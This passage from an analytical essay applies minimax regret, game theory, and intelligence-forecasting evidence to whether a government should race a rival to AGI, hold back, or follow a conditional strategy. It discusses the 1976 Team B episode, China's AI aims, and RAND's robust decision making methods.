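| Axiom | Equal odds | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column duplication: listing a state twice does not change the choice | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
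| Bonus invariance: adding the same amount to every payoff in one state does not change the choice | Satisfies | Violates | Satisfies |
| Row adjunction: a new option may win, but it cannot turn a rejected option into the winner | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |

If each type of rival in the original table is given equal odds, restraint ranks ahead of racing, with an average payoff of about 43 against 37. If an analyst then splits the dominance seeker into military, party-led and commercial versions with the same payoffs, racing moves ahead by 34 to 30, although the analyst has learned nothing about the rival.

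TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) points out that maximin violates bonus invariance, the principle that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change the choice. Suppose a dominance seeker would alarm other countries into giving the government help worth 50, whatever the government did. Restraint's worst result would rise from 10 to 60 while racing's stayed at 30, so maximin would switch from racing to restraint. The regrets would not change, because every payoff against a dominance seeker, including the best, would rise by 50.

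Chernoff showed that a rule satisfying bonus invariance, row adjunction and some milder conditions must act as though each state had a fixed probability. If the rule must also treat all states alike, because the chooser has no reason to think one more likely than another, those probabilities must be equal, which violates column duplication. A chooser without probabilities therefore cannot satisfy all of these conditions. An analyst can subdivide the rival types more easily than invent new strategies, so a government has some reason to give up row adjunction and keep column duplication, as minimax regret does.

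The economist Jörg Stoye later worked out how much independence the rule retains. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) restates his main condition, that adding an option which is never strictly the best in any state can't change the rule's choice among the old options. The rule may still choose the new option over all of them. Sabotage can reverse the ranking because it is strictly the best option against a dominance seeker. If it yielded less than 30 in that state, it could not reverse the ranking.

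In the decoy effect, shoppers move towards a product when the shop adds a slightly worse version of it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret cannot produce this effect, because a dominated option is never strictly the best. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) reports Stoye's proof that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies a list of ten axioms.

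That proof does not make the rule correct. *Maximin Safety* offers comparable axioms for a mirror-image rule, which measures each option's margin above the worst option in each state and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. Both rules pick the conditional strategy in the original table. When sabotage is added as an option, minimax regret still picks the conditional strategy, but the mirror-image rule switches to racing because its smallest margin is 20, compared with 15 for the conditional strategy. Even so, the case for either set of axioms depends on which conditions the chooser finds reasonable.

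*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* extends Stoye's work to a decision-maker who receives information before acting. Its version of the rule ensures that a plan made in advance is still preferred once the information arrives. A government that follows the conditional strategy needs this property, because it plans to race later if it finds its rival racing.

### Losses without a limit

The payoffs in these tables are moderate, but some people think that losing to a dominance seeker, or losing control of AGI, would be infinitely bad. Minimax regret handles such beliefs poorly.

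In the first table, coming second is worth 20. Lowering that figure increases the racing gain. Racing has a smaller maximum regret than restraint if coming second is worth less than −20, and a smaller one than the conditional strategy if it is worth less than −132. By that point, the conditional strategy's largest regret occurs against the passive rival, because holding back leaves an even chance of coming second, while racing would cut that chance to a quarter. If coming second is infinitely bad, racing is the minimax regret choice however large the shared cost is, provided that cost is finite.

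The shared cost can dominate the result in the same way. If it is infinite, racing has infinite regret against a security seeker, and so does the conditional strategy if there is any chance that the government will mistake a security seeker for a racer. With finite costs and a 10 per cent chance of that mistake, restraint still beats the conditional strategy once the shared cost exceeds 180. If both losses are infinite, all three options have an infinite largest regret, and the rule does not distinguish between them.

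The formal theory excludes some of these cases. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) requires payoffs to have an upper limit, because regret is the shortfall from the best possible payoff and would otherwise be infinite. An analyst who assumes the payoff from winning the AI race has no limit therefore can't use the rule.

Expected value has the same problem with infinite losses, since any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. It handles very large but finite losses better than minimax regret does, because it weights them by their probability.

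Puppe and Schlag (2006) examined a similar complaint about maximin, that the state with the lowest payoffs determines the choice, however low those payoffs are. They showed that Milnor's axioms still lead to maximin as long as the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If every payoff in some states is lower than every payoff in the others, the chooser can ignore the bad states without violating the axioms. They found that minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way. So if a government believes that any result against a dominance seeker is worse than any result against other rivals, it can't use the axioms alone to justify basing its choice on the dominance-seeker case.

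A more practical reply is to assign the catastrophe a finite loss and see when the recommendation changes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sets the value of a safe win at 1 and allows the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence to be much larger. It assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the size of the loss and the gap between the two countries, the stable outcome may be that both pause, both race, or the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. For some values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Readers who reject the assumed loss can see how much it would have to change to alter the outcome.

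### A rival that plans

Minimax regret treats the choice as a game against nature, in which the state does not depend on what the chooser does or on what anyone expects. A rival government, however, can plan around the chooser's strategy. Including rival types in the analysis partly answers this objection because the types describe how the rival responds, but those responses are fixed. A dominance seeker that knows the government will race only if it finds evidence has a reason to hide its work and imitate a security seeker. The detection lag captures the effect of that concealment but does not determine when the rival would choose it.

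Game theory usually deals with unknown opponents by giving each player a probability for each type of opponent, which the government lacks. In 2004, Nathanael Hyafil and Craig Boutilier analyzed games with strict type uncertainty, where each player knows which types the opponent might be but has no probabilities for them. A player works out its regret against every type, given the strategy that type is following, and picks the strategy with the smallest maximum regret. In equilibrium, no type of either player wants to change strategy.

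For example, suppose two governments choose at the same time whether to race or hold back. Each is either wary, and estimates the shared cost at 30, or bold, and estimates it at 12. Neither knows which the other is. A bold government races whatever the other does. Suppose a wary government expects a wary rival to hold back. If it races, it gets 50 against that rival instead of 60, a regret of 10. If it holds back, it gets 10 against a bold rival instead of 30, a regret of 20. Racing has the smaller maximum regret, so it races, and a wary rival does the same. Two wary governments therefore get 30 each, when both could have had 60 by holding back.

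Racing looked worse in the original table because a security seeker saw the government race and raced too, which lost the government 30. With simultaneous moves, the rival cannot react, and racing against one that holds back loses only 10. If neither government randomises, mutual restraint between wary governments is stable in this game only if the shared cost is more than twice the racing gain. In the original table, it only had to be larger than the racing gain. Restraint is therefore easier to justify when the rival can see it before deciding what to do.

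In the robust games that Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed in 2006, players know only a range for the payoffs, and each player judges a strategy by its lowest expected payoff within that range, given what the others do. Suppose two governments know only that the shared cost is between 12 and 30. If both hold back, each gets 60. A government that raced alone would get 50 at worst, so mutual restraint is stable. It would not be stable if they knew the cost was 12. Here, worst-case reasoning about the danger favours restraint, whereas in the previous example caution about the rival's type led to a race.

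Menu dependence also arises in games. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player, Ida, who minimises regret and puts the probability of one of her opponent's actions somewhere between 0.25 and 1. With four actions available, she is indifferent between three of them. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. No fixed ranking of her actions can describe these preferences, so an opponent needs to know all the actions available to her to predict her choice. Similarly, if a rival persuaded the government to renounce sabotage, the government would again prefer restraint to racing, even if it had never intended to use sabotage.

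Most models of the AI race assume that each side knows the other's payoffs and plans accordingly. In Root's one-shot game between the United States and China, mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would yield the highest economic growth. Root adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. (By contrast, repeated play could make restraint easier to sustain in the model by Abraham and colleagues.) Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes cumulative risks from misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation.

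Sabotage is thus the equilibrium in Root's game but the worst option in the regret table, where its regret of 60 comes from attacking a security seeker. A government that knew its rival would sabotage it whatever it did could rule out that the rival was a security seeker. But Root's result is a poor guide for a government that is unsure about its rival's aims.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms that can change speed at any time. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk can grow as that firm moves further past the threshold. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race, and safety advances at half of top speed. Keeping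 pace with safety then lowers profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, so both firms do better by keeping pace than by racing if the effective disaster risk from racing is above 5 per cent a year.

The firms may race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high, and both are equilibria in between. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but the firms may still race even when safety research almost keeps up with top-speed development. Pacing is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its competitor responds.

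In the middle range, each side's best course depends on what it expects the other to do, and the model does not supply that expectation. A government that doesn't know how much its rival fears a disaster may not know which range it is in. It can use equilibrium models to work out what a particular kind of rival would do, which helps fill in the columns of a regret table, but not to determine which column applies.

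Some experimental evidence comes from software agents. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, partly on simulated cooking tasks. They created a population of partners that differed in their concern for others and their aversion to losses. As an agent learned, the training procedure shifted the mix towards the partners with whom it did worst, measured by its score in one version, as in maximin, and by its regret in another. The method produced more robust agents than training with copies of themselves or with an even mix of partners, including when the new partners adapted to the agent.

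Villin and colleagues recommend judging an agent by its worst score when it must not fall below some level, as in surgery, and by its regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. They also cite earlier work on an advantage of regret in training. A search for low scores can settle on situations in which no agent could do well, and an agent learns little from those. A search for high regret passes over them because regret is small there.

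These tasks are cooperative, and every partner shares at least some of the agent's goals, so the results are better evidence about dealing with an unfamiliar security seeker than about dealing with a rival that is trying to win.

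## Whether a rival's intentions can be given a probability

Minimax regret is most useful to a government that cannot assign a credible probability to its rival's intentions. American intelligence agencies spent decades trying to judge what the Soviet Union wanted, and in 1976 two groups of analysts drew opposite conclusions from the same files.

### Team A and Team B

US intelligence agencies jointly assessed Soviet nuclear forces in a yearly National Intelligence Estimate. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought these estimates understated the threat, and in August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to authorise a competing analysis. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, resisted the idea, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Team A consisted of the officials already working on that year's estimate. Team B consisted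 of three groups of outside experts. Two studied technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims.

Pipes's group, Team B, had twelve weeks to do its work. According to its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), its task was to find out whether the data supported a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the intelligence estimates implied. The organisers deliberately chose members who already considered the threat more serious than the agencies did.

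The team accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", meaning that they assumed Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. In the estimates, as Team B described them, the Soviet Union was a cautious power that had suffered many invasions and wanted enough weapons to deter another. Team B thought that Soviet leaders wanted worldwide hegemony and were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The two sides agreed on much of what the Soviet Union had built and done, but they disagreed about what it meant:

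| Evidence | Official reading, as Team B described it | Team B's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders avoid provoking the United States | They are prudent | They know they are still the weaker side and will take more risks as that changes |
| Hundreds of hardened command posts | Of limited military significance | Preparation to fight a nuclear war |
| The new Backfire bomber | Mainly for use against Europe and China | Able to reach the United States if refuelled in the air |
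| Much research on finding submarines, but no new system in service | Little chance of success within ten years | Some systems may already be in service |

Bayes' rule shows why the first row matters. It multiplies the odds that the rival is a dominance seeker by how likely the evidence would be from a dominance seeker, divided by how likely it would be from a security seeker. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds and then sees Soviet leaders back away from a confrontation. If a security seeker would do that three times as often as a dominance seeker, the chance that the Soviet Union is a dominance seeker falls from 50 to 25 per cent. But on Team B's theory, a dominance seeker that is still weak would back away just as readily, so the chance stays at 50 per cent and Soviet caution could never count as evidence of limited aims.

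In the anti-submarine case, Team B treated a lack of evidence as a reason for more alarm. It found it hard to understand why so much Soviet research had produced no system in service, and suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one without American analysts noticing.

The official estimates had a similar weakness, since fear of invasion can explain almost any number of weapons. Team B had good grounds for complaining about their record. In 1964 the analysts saw no reason to believe the Soviet Union wanted to match the number of American intercontinental missiles. By 1967–68 they conceded that it might be aiming for parity, and by 1974–75 they thought it a serious possibility that it was seeking superiority.

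Team B's own forecasts did badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had about 235 that year. American missile submarines turned out to be even harder to find than most people had assumed, and by the early 1990s no foreseeable technology looked likely to change that. Team B had seen no sign that Soviet leaders were ready to cut military spending, but in 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976.

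These are mostly errors about weapons, and a wrong count of bombers doesn't show that Soviet leaders wanted only security. Better evidence about their aims came after the Cold War, when John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officials and officers for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995). They concluded that American analysts had overstated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Soviet fear of an American first strike. The interviewees had some reason to present their side as defensive. Still, a government that feared a first strike would also have hardened its command posts, so the hardening fitted a security seeker about as well as a dominance seeker.

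The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) supported outside review and found that the two technical teams had a useful exchange with the agencies. On Soviet aims, it found that the choice of team members had determined the result in advance. The agencies had made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents, and their own discussion of Soviet aims was too short to be useful. The committee did not judge which side was right. Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

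### Knowing intentions and putting odds on them

Political scientists disagree about whether a better-run exercise would have judged Soviet intentions much more reliably. Sebastian Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) argues that great powers can hardly ever be confident that another great power means them no harm. Intentions are in leaders' heads, and leaders have reasons to hide them. The usual evidence, such as speeches, ideology and arms programmes, tends to fit both good and bad intentions. Even a correct reading may not stay correct, because leaders change their minds and lose office. Team B wrote of an "undeviating Soviet commitment" to world hegemony, and eleven years later Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that scrapped the SS-20, one of the missiles that had worried the team most.

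Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are more hopeful. Both start from the idea that some actions would set back a dominance seeker more than a security seeker, so a government that takes them reveals something about its intentions. Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) focuses on arms. Where defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones, a state that buys only defensive weapons gives up offensive capability that an aggressor would want. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) analyses conciliatory gestures that are risky enough to deter a state that is only pretending to seek security. If 80 per cent of security seekers would make a certain concession but only 20 per cent of dominance seekers would, seeing a rival make it lowers a 60 per cent probability that the rival seeks dominance to about 27 per cent.

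This approach is hard to apply to AI because the same data centre can serve customers one month and train a more powerful model the next. An observer who sees it being built learns little about how the owner intends to use it.

A third group of scholars treats a probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. Jeffrey Friedman argues in *War and Chance* (2019) that analysts can therefore always state one, even for a unique event. Nobody can show that a single estimate of 70 per cent was wrong, but if an analyst makes a hundred such estimates, about seventy of the statements should be true. Philip Tetlock scored experts' political forecasts this way for two decades. He also found that experts take full credit for their successes and explain away their failures, so they rarely learn how accurate they are without a score.

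These positions conflict less than they seem to. Rosato denies that leaders can be confident about a rival's intentions, and an official who sees a 40 per cent chance that the rival seeks dominance isn't confident. Friedman and Tetlock hold that the official can always state such a figure, but the figure may still be inaccurate. For a government, the important disagreement is over how accurate these figures are, and scoring forecasts gives some evidence on that.

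### How well officials judge uncertainty

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public test of this kind. The participants were 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, surveyed between 2015 and 2023 at four military colleges in Canada, Italy, Norway and the United States. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true, which produced 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A smaller number were forecasts.

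The officials were much too sure of themselves:

| Chance the officials gave | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 32 per cent |

When they claimed complete certainty, with an answer of 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman also gave each person a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.250. Officials scored 0.280 on average, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. If they had been less certain about every answer, 96 per cent of them would have improved their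 scores.

They also tended to believe whatever the question suggested. For 280 questions, Friedman randomly gave people one of two opposite versions, for example whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should have totalled about 100 per cent, but they totalled 110. This matters for exercises like that of Team B, which began by asking whether Soviet aims were worse than the estimates implied. A team asked whether Soviet aims were less threatening than the estimates implied might well have found evidence for that instead. Friedman advises analysts to divide the probability among several explanations instead of testing a single one.

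Friedman randomly selected some officials to spend about two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence before they began. The reading improved scores modestly. Officials who did it averaged 0.274, still above 0.250, compared with 0.291 for those who did not.

The survey measures quick judgements, which may be worse than those of analysts with months and a full set of files. Friedman reviews earlier studies of real intelligence forecasts, which had mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 Canadian forecasts were underconfident, while Nicholas Miller found that American estimates of nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but later improved.

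Judgements about a rival's type are harder to score, because decades may pass before anyone knows what the rival wanted, if anyone ever does. An agency can ask its analysts to forecast related events with clear outcomes, such as whether the rival will fund a certain project by a certain date. That tests their general skill, but an analyst who forecasts budgets well may still be wrong about what the money is for.

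### China's aims in AI

Some analysts think China's intentions are clear enough to act on. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi used Communist Party documents to argue that China has long had a strategy for displacing the United States, first in Asia and then globally. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *What Does China Want?* (2025), by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, examined some 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and found that China's aims are clear but limited, and mostly domestic. Both camps rely largely on what the party says and reach clear but conflicting answers, a good example of what Dominitz and Manski call "dueling certitudes".

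Even if Doshi is right about China's general strategy, its type in an AI contest remains uncertain, because a government that wanted to lead the world might still fear losing control of AGI enough to hold back if its rival did. Chinese leaders' views on the danger of a race therefore matter at least as much as their ambition. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but a government of either type could say that without giving anything up.

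China's official plans have concentrated on putting AI to use. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The government has funded this, including through a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) set up in January 2025. Some companies have a different goal. Alibaba's chief executive described AGI as the company's main objective, and in February 2025 it announced 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) of spending on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. By comparison, Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year.

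*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers the evidence under four interpretations of what China is doing. It concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as racing in other directions, and attributes this to both the government's priorities and constraints on the industry. If China concentrates on adoption because its leaders prefer it, the pattern may last, but if it does so because its companies lack advanced chips, the pattern may end when they get them. As in the first row of the Team B table, the rival's restraint could reflect either limited aims or limited means.

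American companies are already moving fast, so China would probably race now whether it sought dominance or only security, and seeing it race would not show analysts which it wanted. If China is not racing now, it looks more like a passive rival.

Suppose an analyst gives each of the three types a probability of one third, then decides that the emphasis on adoption is three times as likely from a passive rival as from either of the others. The probabilities become 20 per cent for a dominance seeker, 20 per cent for a security seeker and 60 per cent for a passive rival. With the payoffs in the first regret table, where the shared cost is 30, the conditional strategy has an expected value of 51.4, restraint 50 and racing 42. With a shared cost of 12, racing has an expected value of 60, the conditional strategy 55 and restraint 53.6. Evidence that China is not seriously pursuing AGI therefore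 weakens the case for racing only if a race would be fairly dangerous. If the danger is small, racing offers a chance to get ahead of a rival that will not respond.

CNAS suggests steps the United States could take without waiting for a clear answer. Two of them, tracking the inputs to AGI and opening diplomatic channels with China, would help a government follow the conditional strategy. CNAS also suggests keeping American technology out of Chinese AI development and preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. These steps would be hard to reconcile with holding back, and a security seeker might well treat them as signs of a race.

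### Learning from sources of unknown quality

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability only if the analyst knows how reliable the evidence is, and often nobody does. Team B complained that human sources in the Soviet Union were scarce and always suspected of spreading deliberate falsehoods. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) applies minimax regret to this problem in a general model with two possible states and a series of signals whose quality the observer does not know.

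Here regret is the gap between the observer's belief and the belief of someone who saw the same signals and knew how good they were. The observer chooses a rule for forming beliefs that keeps the largest average gap as small as possible.

Suppose an observer gives even odds that a rival seeks dominance, and an informant then reports that it does. If the informant is worthless, the right belief is still 50 per cent, and if the informant is perfect, it is 100 per cent. With squared error as the measure, minimax regret selects the midpoint, 75 per cent, which is 25 points away from the right belief in either case. Any other belief would be further from one of the two. If the informant reports the opposite, the answer is 25 per cent. Under maximin, the observer would ignore the report, because the worst case is an informant who knows nothing.

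An observer who doesn't know the quality of the reports eventually learns the truth if they carry any information at all, but learns it slowly. When the quality is known, the error after n reports shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−cn), where c is a positive constant. When the quality is unknown, √n replaces n in the exponent. The observer therefore needs on the order of n² reports to learn what an analyst who knew their quality could learn from n. Che and colleagues call this slower learning the "price of robustness". With many reports, the observer also ends up more cautious than the evidence warrants.

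That caution is the opposite of the fault Friedman found in officials, so the rule might help correct it. But the binary-signal version of the model assumes that a signal is never worse than useless. A rival that plants false reports breaks that assumption, since a report that it is peaceful could then be evidence that it isn't. The model also assumes that signals are independent, but ten reports that trace back to one defector are closer to a single report.

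### How precise the probability has to be

A government may not need a precise probability. Suppose that the only possible rivals are a dominance seeker, with probability p, and a security seeker, with probability 1 − p. Compared with holding back, racing gains R against a dominance seeker and loses c, the shared cost, against a security seeker. Racing has the higher expected value when pR is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

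p > c/(c + R)

In the first regret table, R is 20 and c is 30, so the break-even probability is 30/50, or 0.6.

The conditional strategy adds two more break-even points. It scores 15 more than restraint against a dominance seeker, because it catches up after the detection lag, and 2 less against a security seeker, because of the checking. It is therefore better than restraint when p is above 2/17, or about 0.12. Racing scores 5 more than the conditional strategy against a dominance seeker and 28 less against a security seeker, so it is better only when p is above 28/33, or about 0.85.

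| Chance of a dominance seeker | Race | Hold back | Conditional strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 30 | 38.2 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 22.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 15 | 28.3 |

Two advisers who put the chance at 25 and 75 per cent will disagree about policy if racing and restraint are the only options. If the conditional strategy is also available, both should recommend it. An intelligence agency's estimate of "somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent" is then enough to settle the choice. A single report of unknown quality would not change that choice. Under the rule of Che and colleagues, it moves even odds to 25 or 75 per cent, which is still within the agency's range, though it would decide between racing and restraint if those were the only options.

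Friedman's results suggest treating very confident advice with suspicion. An official who gives a 90 per cent chance that the rival seeks dominance is in effect recommending a race, because racing is the best choice above 85 per cent. But in the survey, statements that officials rated at 90 per cent were true only 57 per cent of the time. At 57 per cent, the conditional strategy is well ahead, and even plain restraint is slightly better than racing. Similarly, an official who says 10 per cent is recommending restraint, but statements rated at 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time, and at that probability the conditional strategy is again best. Nobody should apply these corrections mechanically, since they depend on how many of the survey's statements were true. They do show that ordinary overconfidence is large enough to push an adviser's estimate above or below the range in which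 the conditional strategy is best.

The width of the range depends on the other numbers in the table:

| Assumptions | Racing beats restraint above | Conditional strategy is best between |
|---|---|---|
| First regret table | 0.60 | 0.12 and 0.85 |
| Detection lag of 0.75 instead of 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.29 and 0.65 |
| 10 per cent chance of a false alarm | 0.60 | 0.25 and 0.83 |
| Shared cost of 12 instead of 30 | 0.38 | 0.12 and 0.67 |
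| Shared cost of 3 instead of 30 | 0.13 | 0.12 and 0.17 |

Slower detection raises the lower limit of the range and reduces the upper one, and the range disappears when the lag exceeds about 0.93. A low shared cost also reduces the upper limit. In the last row, where racing adds only one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, almost any serious suspicion of the rival justifies racing. Two advisers could therefore agree that there is a 50 per cent chance the rival is a dominance seeker and still disagree about policy, because one puts the shared cost at 30 and the other at 3.

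With the original payoffs, adding a 40 per cent chance of a passive rival makes racing better than restraint once the chance of a dominance seeker passes 44 per cent, instead of 60. The conditional strategy still becomes better than restraint at about 12 per cent, because it loses the same 2 points against a passive rival as against a security seeker.

A government that uses these break-even points can ask its analysts whether they would put the chance that the rival seeks dominance below 12 per cent, above 85 per cent, or in between, which is easier to answer than what the rival wants. Given Friedman's evidence on wording, it should ask a second group for the chance that the rival seeks security, with the limits reversed to 15 and 88 per cent, and look into any large difference between the two groups' answers.

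## Robust decision making at RAND and a munitions plan built with it

Break-even points are easy to find when a table has two or three types of rival and a few numbers, but defence planners often face dozens of unknowns, such as which enemy they will fight, how good its air defences will be and how much money Congress will provide. For problems of that size, RAND analysts developed robust decision making (RDM), a method for testing proposed plans against thousands of simulated futures to find where they fail. It grew out of dissatisfaction with how the Pentagon planned for war.

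### Planning against one approved threat

For much of the Cold War and some years after, American force planners worked from official scenarios in which a named enemy attacked a named place with an agreed number of tanks and aircraft. Analysts used their best estimate for everything else, calculated which forces would win, and listed their assumptions. An agreed scenario made the armed services' plans easier to compare, but the forces that did best in it could do badly in a slightly different war.

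Davis (2012), in a review of RAND's work on uncertainty, considers this practice inadequate even if policymakers know the assumptions and find them reasonable. He compares two strategies that would both probably succeed in the standard case. When two uncertain factors move away from their standard values, one strategy soon fails, while the other still has a chance of success over much more of the range. An analyst who examines only the standard case, or small variations on it, may miss the difference. Davis thinks policymakers gain more from hedging against such failures than from fine-tuning a plan for the standard case.

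In 1993, James Dewar and colleagues published *Assumption-Based Planning*, one of RAND's first remedies, for organisations whose plans rested on unexamined assumptions. According to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the method was primarily meant to help the US Army plan for the medium and long term. Planners look for "load-bearing" assumptions, whose failure would make the plan fail, and ask which of them could fail within the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they choose signposts, which are events that would warn them the assumption was failing. They also plan shaping actions to help keep the assumption true and hedging actions in case it fails anyway.

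For example, a plan to hold back from racing for AGI assumes that the rival will hold back too. A large unexplained purchase of AI chips could be a signpost, an inspection agreement could be a shaping action, and a reserve of computing power could be a hedge.

Steve Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) addressed the misuse of computer models. Planners often treated models of future wars as if they could predict, though nobody can test such models against real cases the way an engineer can test a model of a bridge. Bankes proposed running the models many times with different assumptions. Each run shows what would follow if its assumptions were true, and together the runs show which assumptions matter to the decision.

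In a 2002 RAND report, Davis proposed capabilities-based planning as an alternative to planning around the approved threat. Planners look for forces that fit within a budget and could cope with a wide range of enemies and circumstances. The Pentagon had already adopted the idea in its 2001 defence review, which put more weight on how an adversary might fight than on who the adversary might be.

This partly avoids the question of intentions. A planner who wants to be able to stop an armoured invasion within ten days does not have to predict which country will launch it. A government choosing between racing and restraint in AI cannot avoid the question so easily.

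Lempert, Popper and Bankes brought these ideas together in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes their method as a combination of decision analysis, assumption-based planning, scenarios and exploratory modelling. The book dealt with policy over a century, and planners had usually relied on a few written scenarios for periods that long. Peter Schwartz, a leading advocate of scenario planning, had recommended only two or three, so that people could keep them in mind. A computer can keep track of thousands of scenarios, but someone then has to draw usable conclusions from them.

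### How robust decision making works

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes robust decision making (RDM) as a cycle of four steps: structuring the decision, generating cases, scenario discovery and weighing trade-offs. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the procedure with an early climate study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

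Analysts and officials structure the decision by listing what they do not know, the policies they could choose, and the results they care about, along with a model that connects them. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy, and a combination of the two. Their model simulated energy users with different preferences, whose choices affected the economy and therefore one another's later choices.

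Next, the analysts run each policy through many cases, each of which is a complete set of values for the unknowns. Robalino and Lempert could fix some values, such as the 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. For others they had only a range, such as 0 to 0.1 for the effect of energy costs on economic growth. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 representative ones. They then identified the five unknowns that mattered most to the choice of policy, varied those, and held the others at their average values.

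Analysts score each policy in each case, either by its regret or by whether it meets a fixed threshold. Robalino and Lempert used regret. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the new technologies became cheaper as production grew or people learned about them by adopting them. The study also mapped the best policy for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy with these features. The combination was best when both probabilities were moderate or large. This result is like a break-even point for the chance of a dominance seeker, but with two probabilities instead of one.

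RDM analysts then use scenario discovery to look for a short description of the cases in which a policy fails. They often do this with the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM searches for "boxes", or ranges of a few unknowns in which failures are common.

The conditional strategy from the regret tables can show how PRIM works. In this example, the rival is a dominance seeker, so the strategy's regret is L × R, where L is the detection lag and R is the racing gain. L ranges from 0 to 1 and R from 0 to 40, which is R's full range if arriving first is worth 80 more than arriving second. The strategy counts as a failure if its regret exceeds 10. If the analysts spread their cases evenly over both ranges, the strategy fails in about 40 per cent of them.

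PRIM begins with a box that contains every case. It tries cutting a thin slice, often 5 per cent of the remaining cases, from either end of each range, and makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. Then it repeats the process with the smaller box. In this example it first removes cases with a very short lag or a very small racing gain, because none of them are failures. It is "patient" in making many small cuts, so that one bad cut does little damage. The analyst ends up with a series of shrinking boxes to choose from:

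| Box | Share of all failures that fall inside the box | Share of cases inside the box that are failures |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 per cent | 40 per cent |
| L above 0.3 and R above 12 | 98 per cent | 81 per cent |
| L above 0.4 and R above 16 | 84 per cent | 94 per cent |
| L above 0.5 and R above 20 | 62 per cent | 100 per cent |

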